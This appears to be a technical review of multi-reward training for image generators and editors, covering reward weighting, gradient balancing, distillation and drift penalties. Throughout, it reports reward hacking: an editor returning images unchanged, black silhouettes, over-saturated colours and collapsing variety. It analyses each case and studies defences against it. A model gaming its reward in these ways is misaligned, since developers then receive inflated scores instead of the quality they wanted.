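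The filter doesn't solve the noise problem. It would probably keep the prompt with the nearly identical faces, because the instruction scores vary enough by themselves. It could also drop a prompt on which two rewards vary widely in opposite directions, since their sum would stay almost constant. And it measures the generator before training, so a prompt that was informative at first may not stay so.

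The Qwen team also sorts the remaining prompts into categories such as portrait, landscape, typography and general, and gives each category its own weights. The portrait reward counts for more on portrait prompts, and alignment counts for more on typography prompts. The Qwen report doesn't publish its weights, but for an invented example, if the weights for alignment, aesthetics and portrait quality were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for portraits, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for typography, a picture with normalised scores of +1, 0 and −1 would get −0.1 under the portrait weights and +0.5 under the typography weights. Xu and colleagues say the categories keep the generator from settling into one dominant style, but they don't show what happens without the categories.

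Changing the weights also has less effect than expected when one reward is much easier to raise than another. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was easier, so the model learned that first, and correctness suffered. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

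Liu and colleagues had more success when they counted the length reward only if the answer was correct. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### The editor that learned to do nothing

In image editing, the consistency reward is even easier to exploit, because an editor can get a perfect score by changing nothing. Zhao and colleagues, who built FIRM-Edit, used its execution and consistency scores to train Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and at first weighted them equally, but the editor learned to return its input almost unchanged.

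They then tried two other formulas. The table shows results on GEdit-Bench, where a VLM scores edits out of 10, and on ImgEdit, which is scored out of 5.

| Reward used in training | GEdit-Bench: following the instruction | GEdit-Bench: picture quality | GEdit-Bench: overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5·execution + 0.5·consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
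| 0.6·execution + 0.4·consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| execution·(0.6 + 0.4·consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Equal weights reduced the overall score from 7.54 to 1.06. Picture quality rose to its highest value in the same run, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing flaws. A developer who tracked only picture quality would have thought the model was improving.

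A little arithmetic explains the results. Compare an untouched image with a partial edit that makes some of the requested change and damages some of the background:

| Result | Execution | Consistency | Equal sum | 0.6/0.4 sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched image | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partial edit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Complete edit, everything else changed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

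The equal sum ranks the untouched image above the partial edit, so an editor that can't yet make good edits gets a higher reward for making none. The 0.6/0.4 sum ranks the partial edit higher, but only by 0.04. The product gives an untouched image a reward of 0. Raising consistency from 0 to 1 in the product adds 0.4 times the execution score, which is 0.4 for a complete edit and 0 for an image with no edit.

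In the main text, Zhao and colleagues write that the shortcut survived in a milder form in the 0.6/0.4 run. In the appendix, they write that the editor carried out more instructions but paid too little attention to the source picture. Under either account, no choice of fixed weights removes the trade-off. The collapse to 1.06 is far too large to be chance. The gain from using the product, from the original editor's 7.54 to 7.84, is much smaller and depends on the VLM's judgement.

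Qwen's normalisation wouldn't prevent this failure by itself. In a group with one untouched image and three partial edits like the one in the table, the untouched image gets −1.73 for execution and +1.73 for consistency, and each partial edit gets +0.58 and −0.58. With equal weights these cancel, so the group gives no signal. With unequal weights, the editor moves towards the shortcut if consistency has the larger weight, and away from it if execution does.

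The Qwen editing rewards have a similar weakness, because an editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets a perfect face score. Xu and colleagues don't report that their editor did this, and a large enough weight on instruction-following would discourage it.

The sum also doesn't enforce their principle that matching the prompt comes first. With equal weights, a picture with normalised scores of −1 for alignment and +1.5 for both aesthetics and portrait quality gets a combined score of +0.67. Training would make that picture more likely, although it matches the prompt worse than the average picture in its group.

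The black silhouettes that a generator drew for short prompts, when Zhao and colleagues trained it on instruction-following alone, are a parallel case. The easy reward there was alignment, so they made quality the bonus:

alignment·(0.4 + 0.6·quality)

A silhouette with full alignment and no quality falls from 1 to 0.40, while a proper picture with 0.9 for alignment and 0.8 for quality gets 0.79. Quality needs a large share in this formula because a silhouette already satisfies the prompt, so only the quality bonus separates it from a proper picture. The researchers compared different formulas only for editing, so it isn't known how much the exact numbers matter for generation.

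### Switching rewards on and off

A reward can also apply to only some prompts or pictures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a classifier to identify strict prompts and counts its questions about unwanted content only for those. FLUX.2 [dev] trained this way won 64.2% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 60.5% when the questions applied to every prompt. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

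The same work also includes detectors for specific faults, such as garbled text that nobody requested. One way to use a detector is to add its verdict to the sum as another reward. The researchers found it better to use it as a veto on the preference score z, after normalising that score:

z stays the same if the detector finds no fault, and becomes min(z, 0) if it finds one

A picture with garbled text that would otherwise have z = +1.5 drops to 0, while one already at −0.5 stays there. Pictures without the fault get no bonus, so the generator can't gain reward just by satisfying the detector. The veto led to a win rate of 63.5%, against 52.6% when the verdict was an added reward, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same ranking. However, the generator trained without any detectors won 64.2%. The veto is therefore a better way to use a detector than an added reward, but it didn't improve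 the overall win rate in this test.

### Balancing the updates instead of the scores

All these methods combine the rewards into one number before computing the update. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARBLE* that this dilutes the signal, because many pictures are informative about only one or two rewards. For example, a picture of a cat with no text in it can't be used to judge whether the generator spells words correctly.

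Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards and computed a separate gradient for each, which is the change to the network's weights that would improve that reward fastest. In 80% of the batches they measured, the update from an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards pointed against at least one of these gradients, so a small step along the update would make the generator worse on the corresponding reward.

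When the gradients of two rewards are added, the larger one can dominate the update and harm the other reward. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (3, 0) for the first reward and (−0.5, 0.87) for the second. The dot product of their sum, (2.5, 0.87), with the second gradient is about −0.5, so the update lowers the second reward. If the first gradient is shortened to (1, 0), so that both have length 1, their average is (0.25, 0.43). Its dot product with each gradient is about 0.25, so the update raises both rewards.

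MARBLE applies this idea to any number of rewards. It scales every gradient to length 1, giving g_1 to g_K, and looks for weights α_1 to α_K, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

‖α_1·g_1 + … + α_K·g_K‖²

The shortest such combination never points against any of the gradients. Computing a gradient for every reward at every step would be slow, so MARBLE updates the combination's weights only at intervals. Between updates, it uses the latest weights to average the separately normalised advantages. This is Qwen's formula, except that the weights come from the gradients instead of from a developer. Training ran at 97% of the ordinary speed.

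All five rewards improved together, but the generator had trained on those same rewards. The 80% figure comes from a sum of raw scores, so it doesn't show how often separately normalised rewards, as in the Qwen system, would conflict.

### A target for each prompt

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues, who also developed the ICT and HP scores, propose abandoning the weighted sum. They point out that the best achievable score differs from prompt to prompt, and argue that a single target for all prompts therefore causes reward hacking, because on some prompts the generator can approach the target only by exploiting the reward models.

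The usual loss can be written as C − (w_1·R_1 + … + w_K·R_K), where C is a shared target. Because C is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so training keeps pushing the weighted sum of rewards higher without stopping at the target. The new method sets a target for each prompt.

The method relies on Pareto dominance. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and those that no other picture dominates form the prompt's Pareto front. For example, a picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and another with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 can both be on the front, because the first is better on the first reward and the second is better on the second.

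During training, the generator makes new pictures that fall short of the front, say E with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and F with 0.4 and 0.6. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another. The cost of a match here is the squared distance between the scores:

- E to P and F to Q cost 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21
- E to Q and F to P cost 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41

The first matching requires a smaller total change in scores, so training pushes picture E towards target P's scores and picture F towards target Q's. It does this by sending gradients through the reward models, as DRaFT does. In practice, the algorithm can match a picture partly to each of several targets. Once a picture reaches the Pareto front, it no longer pushes the generator towards higher scores.

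A later stage uses better pictures from the current batch as new targets. GPT-4o periodically checks the generator's pictures for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the system drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

Ba and colleagues started with four rewards: ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS. They measured how often the trained generator's picture beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP. The rate was 48.0% with the new method, at most 29.8% with any weighted sum, and 36.2% after training on HP alone. This measure favours the new method, because its later stage trains only on ICT and HP, while the weighted sums also include CLIP and HPS. The new method had a smaller lead when the picture had to win on all four rewards, with a rate of 17.1% against 13.7%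 for HP alone.

The human votes are more convincing. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the new method to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to one of the weighted sums 79.6% of the time, and to training on HP alone only 61.3% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from choosing a good reward and dropping weaker ones rather than from the matching. The matching does seem to help, since removing it cut the success rate on ICT and HP from 48.0% to 18.2%.

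### Two teachers and one student

The Qwen team also faces a conflict between tasks. Xu and colleagues write that a model trained to generate new pictures may get worse at editing, and vice versa, so they train a separate copy for each task and then have to combine the two copies into one model.

Merging models by averaging their weights takes little computation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* averages the LoRA add-ons from two runs, one with the veto and one without. The averaged model won 66.0% of comparisons with the original, against 64.2% and 63.5% for the separate runs. The separate runs had weaknesses on different prompts, with 204 and 234 clear losses but only 92 in common. Averaging two versions from the same run gave only 64.4%. In live votes, however, the averaged model was rated 1202, with a margin of error of 13 points,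 against 1190 for the run without the veto, so the extra gain may be too small for people to notice. Both runs also trained the same skill, whereas the Qwen team has to merge generation with editing.

Xu and colleagues use on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to copy teacher models along the student's own generation steps. The student starts as the original pre-trained model. It generates a picture from noise, and the program saves every intermediate state x_1 to x_N. At each state, the teacher for that task also predicts a velocity, and training minimises

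average of the sum over n of ‖v_student(x_n, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_n, t_n, c)‖²

where the average is over prompts and the student's own paths. The generation teacher supplies the target for new pictures and the editing teacher for edits. Only the teacher in use has to be in the graphics processor's memory.

In on-policy distillation, the student learns what the teacher would do from the states that the student itself reaches. If it learned only from states that the teacher passes through, it would get no training in recovering from its own small errors, which add up along the path.

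Xu and colleagues justify the loss with an upper bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution of pictures has to move to become another:

distance ≤ √(average squared velocity difference) · exp(∫ L_t dt)

The average is over the student's paths, and L_t limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between similar states. L_t depends only on the teacher, so the student can lower the bound only by matching velocities better. But the bound may be very loose. If L_t were 5 throughout, the second factor would be about 148, so even a small velocity difference would guarantee little about the finished pictures.

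The stage also reduces the compute needed to run the model. The teachers use classifier-free guidance (CFG) to predict velocities, and the student learns to produce the guided result in a single pass without CFG. The student also no longer needs the reward models.

The main alternative is to train one model on both tasks and all the rewards together. Xu and colleagues tried this and compared the results in sample pictures. They judge that the jointly trained model improved on the original, but that the distilled model had sharper details and followed prompts more accurately. In the sample edits, the jointly trained model still changed some faces and left some edits incomplete.

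The paper concludes that the measurements confirm the advantage of distillation over joint training, but the published benchmark scores and human votes compare only the original model with the final one, not with the jointly trained model. They also leave out the two teachers, so there is no way to tell how much skill the student lost in copying them. The distilled model had an extra stage of training, with guided teachers, which could explain part of any difference from the jointly trained model.

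Distillation avoids direct conflict between the two sets of rewards, but it doesn't correct the teachers' mistakes. The loss measures only how closely the student matches the teachers, not whether the pictures are good. If the portrait reward led the generation teacher to give everyone smooth skin, or the editing teacher learned to protect faces by changing too little, the student learns to do the same.

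## How generators exploit reward models, and what limits it

Training favours pictures that the reward model overrates, even if such pictures were rare when the reward model was tested. Many of a teacher model's mistakes come from its reward model in this way, and a student distilled from several teachers copies their mistakes.

### Why a learned scorer fails as the only target

A picture's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error. The error tends to be small for pictures like those the reward model learned from, and larger for unfamiliar ones. Suppose it is at most 0.2 for familiar pictures but can reach 3 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar picture with a true quality of 4 then scores at most 4.2, while an unfamiliar one with a true quality of 2 can score 5. If the generator makes that unfamiliar picture, training will lead it to make more pictures like that one.

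Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of language and image models. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better result. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and for these the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

*CoRe* (2026) found that a video generator trained against a fixed reward model learned to exploit it. The generated videos clustered in a separate region where the reward model gave scores of about 0.9, while real videos got a wider range of scores. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones.

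*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack, which is a search for a small change to a picture that fools a network. Methods such as DRaFT do something similar when they follow the gradient of the score. The paper's defence slightly disturbs both the picture and the reward model's weights before computing that gradient, so that narrow peaks in the score have less influence. This defence needs the reward model's gradients, so it doesn't directly suit GRPO with a remote scorer.

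A reward model can also be a bad target because it measures only part of what users want. The editor that returned its input and the generator that drew black silhouettes both exploited such rewards.

Generators can exploit a reward model even when it is trained on a very large set of human votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a preference reward model trained on about 5 million votes comparing pictures from more than 100 generators. When the researchers trained FLUX.2 [dev] on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. The best of five versions saved during training won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best version of Ideogram 4, which was also trained on a reward for correct lettering, won 26.6%.

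A single preference score combines many qualities, so extra beauty can make up for a missing object. FLUX.2 [dev] matched its prompts less and less well during training, while its aesthetic win rate stayed at or above 50%.

More votes helped when the preference score was one of several rewards. The win rate was 53.7% with a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

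### One generator, four reward settings

Hong and colleagues compared these failures by training the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four different rewards. Janus-Pro builds a picture from a sequence of image tokens, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. One run used the preference score HPSv2, another used the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third used ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight learned scores.

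Training with HPSv2 as the reward raised the HPSv2 score and a predicted aesthetic rating, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and had vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. Soon after step 1,200, the scores began to collapse. The Grounding DINO and ORM runs each raised the score used as the reward, but HPSv2, the aesthetic rating and the quality score DeQA fell. Their pictures were simple scenes centred on the objects named in the prompts, with less variety and realism.

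Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier but smaller gains, and the colours remained over-saturated. Scores from PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which no run used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any run. This suggests that the generators were mostly learning to produce what their own reward models scored highly.

All four runs also produced malformed structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues tested a range of scorers on the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures described earlier, counting a tie as half right.

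| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

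ORM and Grounding DINO give both pictures the same score in many pairs, so they mostly fail to discourage flaws. MANIQA scores the flawed picture higher in 60% of pairs, so training on it could encourage flaws.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. Its score is the probability that a general-purpose VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. VQAScore similarly uses the probability of "yes".

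Only the wording of the question changes, while the VLM's weights stay the same. An automatic procedure starts with a one-sentence question and about 200 labelled examples. It collects the examples that the VLM gets wrong, suggests reasons for the mistakes and rewrites the question, then keeps the best versions and repeats the process. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements.

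The 80% accuracy may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper doesn't describe a separate set of pairs for testing the optimised question.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to their four runs and to T2I-R1, an existing training method that combines several rewards. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o rated the resulting pictures on criteria including realism and aesthetics.

| Original rewards | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
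|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case, while aesthetics fell only in the three runs that included HPSv2. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of exaggerated colours. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic rating shares some of HPSv2's bias towards strong colour.

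GPT-4o rated the small generator's pictures higher after every training run, even without ArtifactReward, than before training, when they scored only 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics. This benchmark therefore shows no overall harm to the small generator. The damage is clearer in Janus-Pro-7B, where training on HPSv2 alone raised aesthetics from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. With ArtifactReward added, realism reached 0.66.

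People labelled the flawed pictures, but the gains after training were measured with learned models. ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer that gets about one pair in five wrong, so a generator trained on it for longer might learn to exploit it too.

### Damage that Qwen's rewards didn't measure

In the Qwen system, Xu and colleagues found that the choice of denoising steps to train on affected how quickly hacking began. When they trained on all 40 steps of each rollout, hacking appeared rapidly and the images degraded within a few iterations. They then trained on a subset of steps, mostly noisy ones near the start.

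The noisy steps determine a picture's layout and content, which Xu and colleagues consider safer targets. The later steps add fine detail, where small patterns might raise a score without improving the picture. The researchers say only that the restriction to noisy steps slows hacking, and they don't report which steps they chose or give a measured comparison.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* provides independent evidence that the early steps matter most. The researchers tested 33 prompts on which reinforcement learning had helped a lot. When the trained model ran only the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. A developer may lose little by leaving later steps out of training when the goal is correct content. The result is weaker evidence about texture, which Qwen's aesthetic reward is also meant to improve.

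*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that generators exploit reward models because every generation step receives the same final score, although the steps serve different purposes. This can encourage repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Choosing a subset of steps, as the Qwen team does, reduces how many receive the score but doesn't make the score more specific to each step.

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) caused a less visible problem. Xu and colleagues tried three set-ups:

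- With CFG in both the rollouts and the loss, training became unstable and the pictures collapsed into incoherence.
- Without CFG in either, rewards rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost its ability to produce specific styles and to depict well-known celebrities.
- With CFG in the rollouts only, training stayed stable and the generator kept these abilities.

They adopted the third set-up. They explain the second result by arguing that the original generator needs CFG to express everything it learned in pre-training. Without CFG, the rollouts for a particular painting style may barely show that style, so GRPO has no good example to reinforce.

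The listed rewards don't cover these abilities, which would explain why the reward curve kept rising. A picture with the right number of attractive people in the right clothes could score well even if it had the wrong style and nobody looked like the requested celebrity. The remedy protects the rollouts but leaves this gap in the rewards. Xu and colleagues support the comparison with sample pictures for four prompts but no measurement of style or knowledge.

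Including style questions in the checklist doesn't fully solve the problem. The FLUX.2 [dev] run with a 64.2% win rate used such a checklist, but when the same researchers examined 205 of its failures, they found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style, such as that of Elsa Beskow's storybook illustrations.

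Excessive realism is harder to judge from a single picture than garbled text is. A VLM therefore compared each new picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and chose the more photorealistic. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The check applied only to prompts for which a photographic look would be wrong.

### Fewer different pictures

Without a penalty for drift, a generator gets the highest possible average reward by always making the single highest-scoring picture for a prompt. With the KL penalty from the general objective, the ideal distribution is instead

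p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original generator is equally likely to make two pictures, which score 3.0 and 3.2. If the penalty weight β is 1, the ideal generator makes the second picture 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, although the scores differ only slightly. Real training may stop far from this ideal, but a weaker penalty moves the ideal closer to making a single picture.

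*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) measured how much less varied a model's pictures became after Flow-GRPO training. The researchers generated eight pictures for each of 200 prompts and compared their embeddings from the vision network DINOv2. The average distance between pictures from the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

Some of this drop could be an improvement, because wrong pictures differ from each other in many ways. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on correct pictures only, using the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three correct pictures. The distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so correct pictures had also become more alike, especially for prompts about counting, where only 58% of the original distance remained.

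Scores for single pictures can completely miss a loss of variety between pictures. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. Faces became nearly identical across random seeds, and body proportions became distorted. Yet the average of three other learned scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), each measured relative to the original generator, rose by 16%.

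Less variety makes a generator less useful to anyone who asks for several pictures to choose from. It can also change which kinds of people appear in the pictures, a problem the next section covers.

One remedy is to reward variety directly. DRIFT, introduced in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), adds a reward for differences within a group of rollouts. In tests with PickScore and HPSv2, it balanced reward and variety better than GRPO with a KL penalty, which only partly prevented the loss of variety. CADS, which adds variety at generation time, did better than DRIFT on most measures of variety but had a lower reward. A variety bonus needs a quality reward alongside it, because random defects also make pictures differ.

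### The cost of drift penalties

A drift penalty protected quality and variety in the Flow-GRPO experiments, but *GARDO* (2025) argues that the penalty also slows learning, because it pulls the new generator towards the original, which is usually worse than the one the developer wants. *GARDO* also argues that the penalty discourages useful pictures that the original would almost never make.

According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), GARDO addresses reward exploitation by applying an extra penalty only to pictures whose reward is uncertain. It also moves the reference network gradually towards the current one and adds a reward for variety. A moving reference gives the generator more freedom but no longer ties it firmly to the original network.

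The choice of drift measure also matters. Reverse KL, the usual choice, mainly penalises the generator for making pictures that the original model would rarely make, while forward KL mainly penalises it for no longer making pictures that the original would. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a compromise that compares both models' distributions with their average. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) tested all three on two generators, with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

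Reverse KL produced the largest differences between pictures on several measures, although one might expect forward KL to preserve the most variety. JS gave more balanced results across the measures. The best choice therefore depends partly on which measure of variety a developer trusts.

### When to stop

A developer can also stop training before the damage becomes serious. In work on multi-reward alignment, Ba and colleagues trained a generator to maximize only its CLIP score and tracked other scores. HPS and HP both measure preference. The figures are changes from the original generator's scores.

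| Training step | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain with almost no loss on the other two scores. But the CLIP curve alone doesn't show that training should stop there, so the developer needs a second measurement, preferably one that doesn't share the reward's weaknesses.

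Ba and colleagues object that early stopping doesn't remove the cause of reward hacking. It also can't help when training on the reward never improves the model. When FLUX.2 [dev] was trained on preferences alone, even the best of five saved versions was no better than the original.

Training on several rewards can delay reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on GenEval alone soon produced pictures with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding other rewards delayed this hacking and made it less severe, but shortcuts could still take over after enough training, so the paper recommends early stopping even with several rewards.

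### Repairing the clip

GRPO's clip is meant to keep an update from raising the probability ratio ρ much above 1 + δ, but Wang and colleagues found that it hardly ever takes effect in Flow-GRPO.

The reason lies in the bell curve that gives each step its probability. Suppose an update moves the centre of the curve by d times its width. For states drawn from the old curve,

log ρ = −d²/2 − d·z

where z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is always negative. If d is 2, ρ exceeds 1 in only 16% of cases, and if d is 4, in about 2%. A picture contains so many values that small changes to each can add up to a large d.

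In the measured Flow-GRPO run, no ratio exceeded the clip's upper limit at any step, but many fell below its lower limit at the last step. Clipping therefore limited some updates away from low-scoring pictures but none towards high-scoring ones.

GRPO-Guard adds d²/2 back to log ρ so that its average is zero, and rescales the result so that one limit suits every step. It also reduces the variation in update size between denoising steps from about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold.

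The table compares training with and without GRPO-Guard. DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for image generators. The last two columns show the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original generator set to 1.

| Generator and method | Reward | Reward score | With GRPO-Guard | Other scores | With GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
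| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard's repaired clip kept nearly all of the reward and removed much of the damage, without a drift penalty. In the ordinary text-rendering run, lettering gradually filled most of the picture, whereas GRPO-Guard kept the rest of the scene. Human raters compared 100 pairs from the GenEval and text tasks and clearly favoured GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall quality.

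On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate, so smaller updates may explain part of its improvement. Less training alone can't explain it, because GRPO-Guard reached about the same reward in the same number of steps.

Qwen's choice to train mainly on the early, noisiest denoising steps may slow hacking, but the generator can still learn shortcuts at those steps. Wang and colleagues examined what a hacked generator predicted at each stage of denoising. At the noisiest steps, it already produced bare layouts with only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table.

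GRPO-Guard limits how fast a generator can exploit a reward but doesn't correct the reward, as its developers acknowledge. DiffusionNFT doesn't have the clipping fault because it doesn't use the ratio ρ, but it was the method used in the FLUX.2 [dev] run that gained nothing from preference training.

### Updating the reward model

If hacking begins when a generator makes pictures unfamiliar to the reward model, a developer can retrain the reward model on those pictures. *CoRe* proposes training the reward model and the video generator together for this reason. The main drawback is that someone has to label new outputs throughout training.

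Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but the reward model and the generator may then converge on the same mistakes. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite work on language models in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge. They conclude that updates need either human preferences from outside the loop or adversarial training of the reward model specifically against the generator's exploits.

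The two fault detectors for FLUX.2 [dev] are a slower, manual version of this idea. The researchers trained a generator, looked for its exploits and started a second run with detectors for them. This changed what the generator was good at but, as described in the previous section, didn't raise its overall win rate. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3% without the detectors, and matching the prompt accounted for 16%, up from 9%.

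### Anchoring to real images

Another defence is to keep training on real images while the generator learns from rewards. *CoRe* tested this on video by adding the ordinary pre-training loss. Training then continued for 1,000 steps, whereas without the loss the videos began to blur at around step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

| Measure | Start | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
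| Reward | 0.636 | 0.742 |
| Amount of movement | 68.1 | 27.8 |
| Image quality | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| Variety, relative to real videos | 1.16 | 0.74 |

The anchor prevented a sudden collapse but not a gradual decline. Movement fell by more than half while the reward rose, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

Data-regularised Diffusion RL (DDRL) uses real data in place of the usual reference network. It measures the generator's drift with forward KL on a fixed set of examples, which penalises the generator for becoming less likely to produce images like them. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DDRL as tested at industrial scale.

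PortraitGen's gain from adding real photographs to its training groups is also evidence for anchoring in still images, although its own reward model measured that gain. Anchoring requires suitable images, and the generator also learns any faults they contain. Portrait photographs are easy to find, but a developer who wants to preserve unusual painting styles or surreal scenes also needs examples of those.

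## Bias about beauty, race and gender in reward models

A reward model can steer a generator towards features that people like but that have nothing to do with image quality. If raters asked to pick the better image choose the one with the prettier face, the reward model learns to score attractive people higher, and training then changes who appears in the generated images. Two audits from 2026 looked for such biases, one about attractiveness and the other about race and gender.

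### Why raters prefer attractive faces

People tend to credit attractive strangers with unrelated qualities such as kindness, intelligence and success, a bias psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether it also affects judgements of image quality.

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

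The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated images can't explain the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker with the fidelity wording (p = 0.028 for the difference). Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no clear difference.

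These p-values are evidence that the effect exists, but they don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it first. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or styling, although none was labeled "blurry" in the collection.

### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn votes between pairs of images into Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such votes, matching the less attractive real photograph in each set of four faces against the more attractive AI-generated face. The real photographs shared one rating and the AI-generated faces shared another, both starting at 1500. Over 10,000 simulations, the real photographs finished at 1438 on average and the AI-generated faces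 at 1562. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of about 124 points corresponds to winning 67% of votes.

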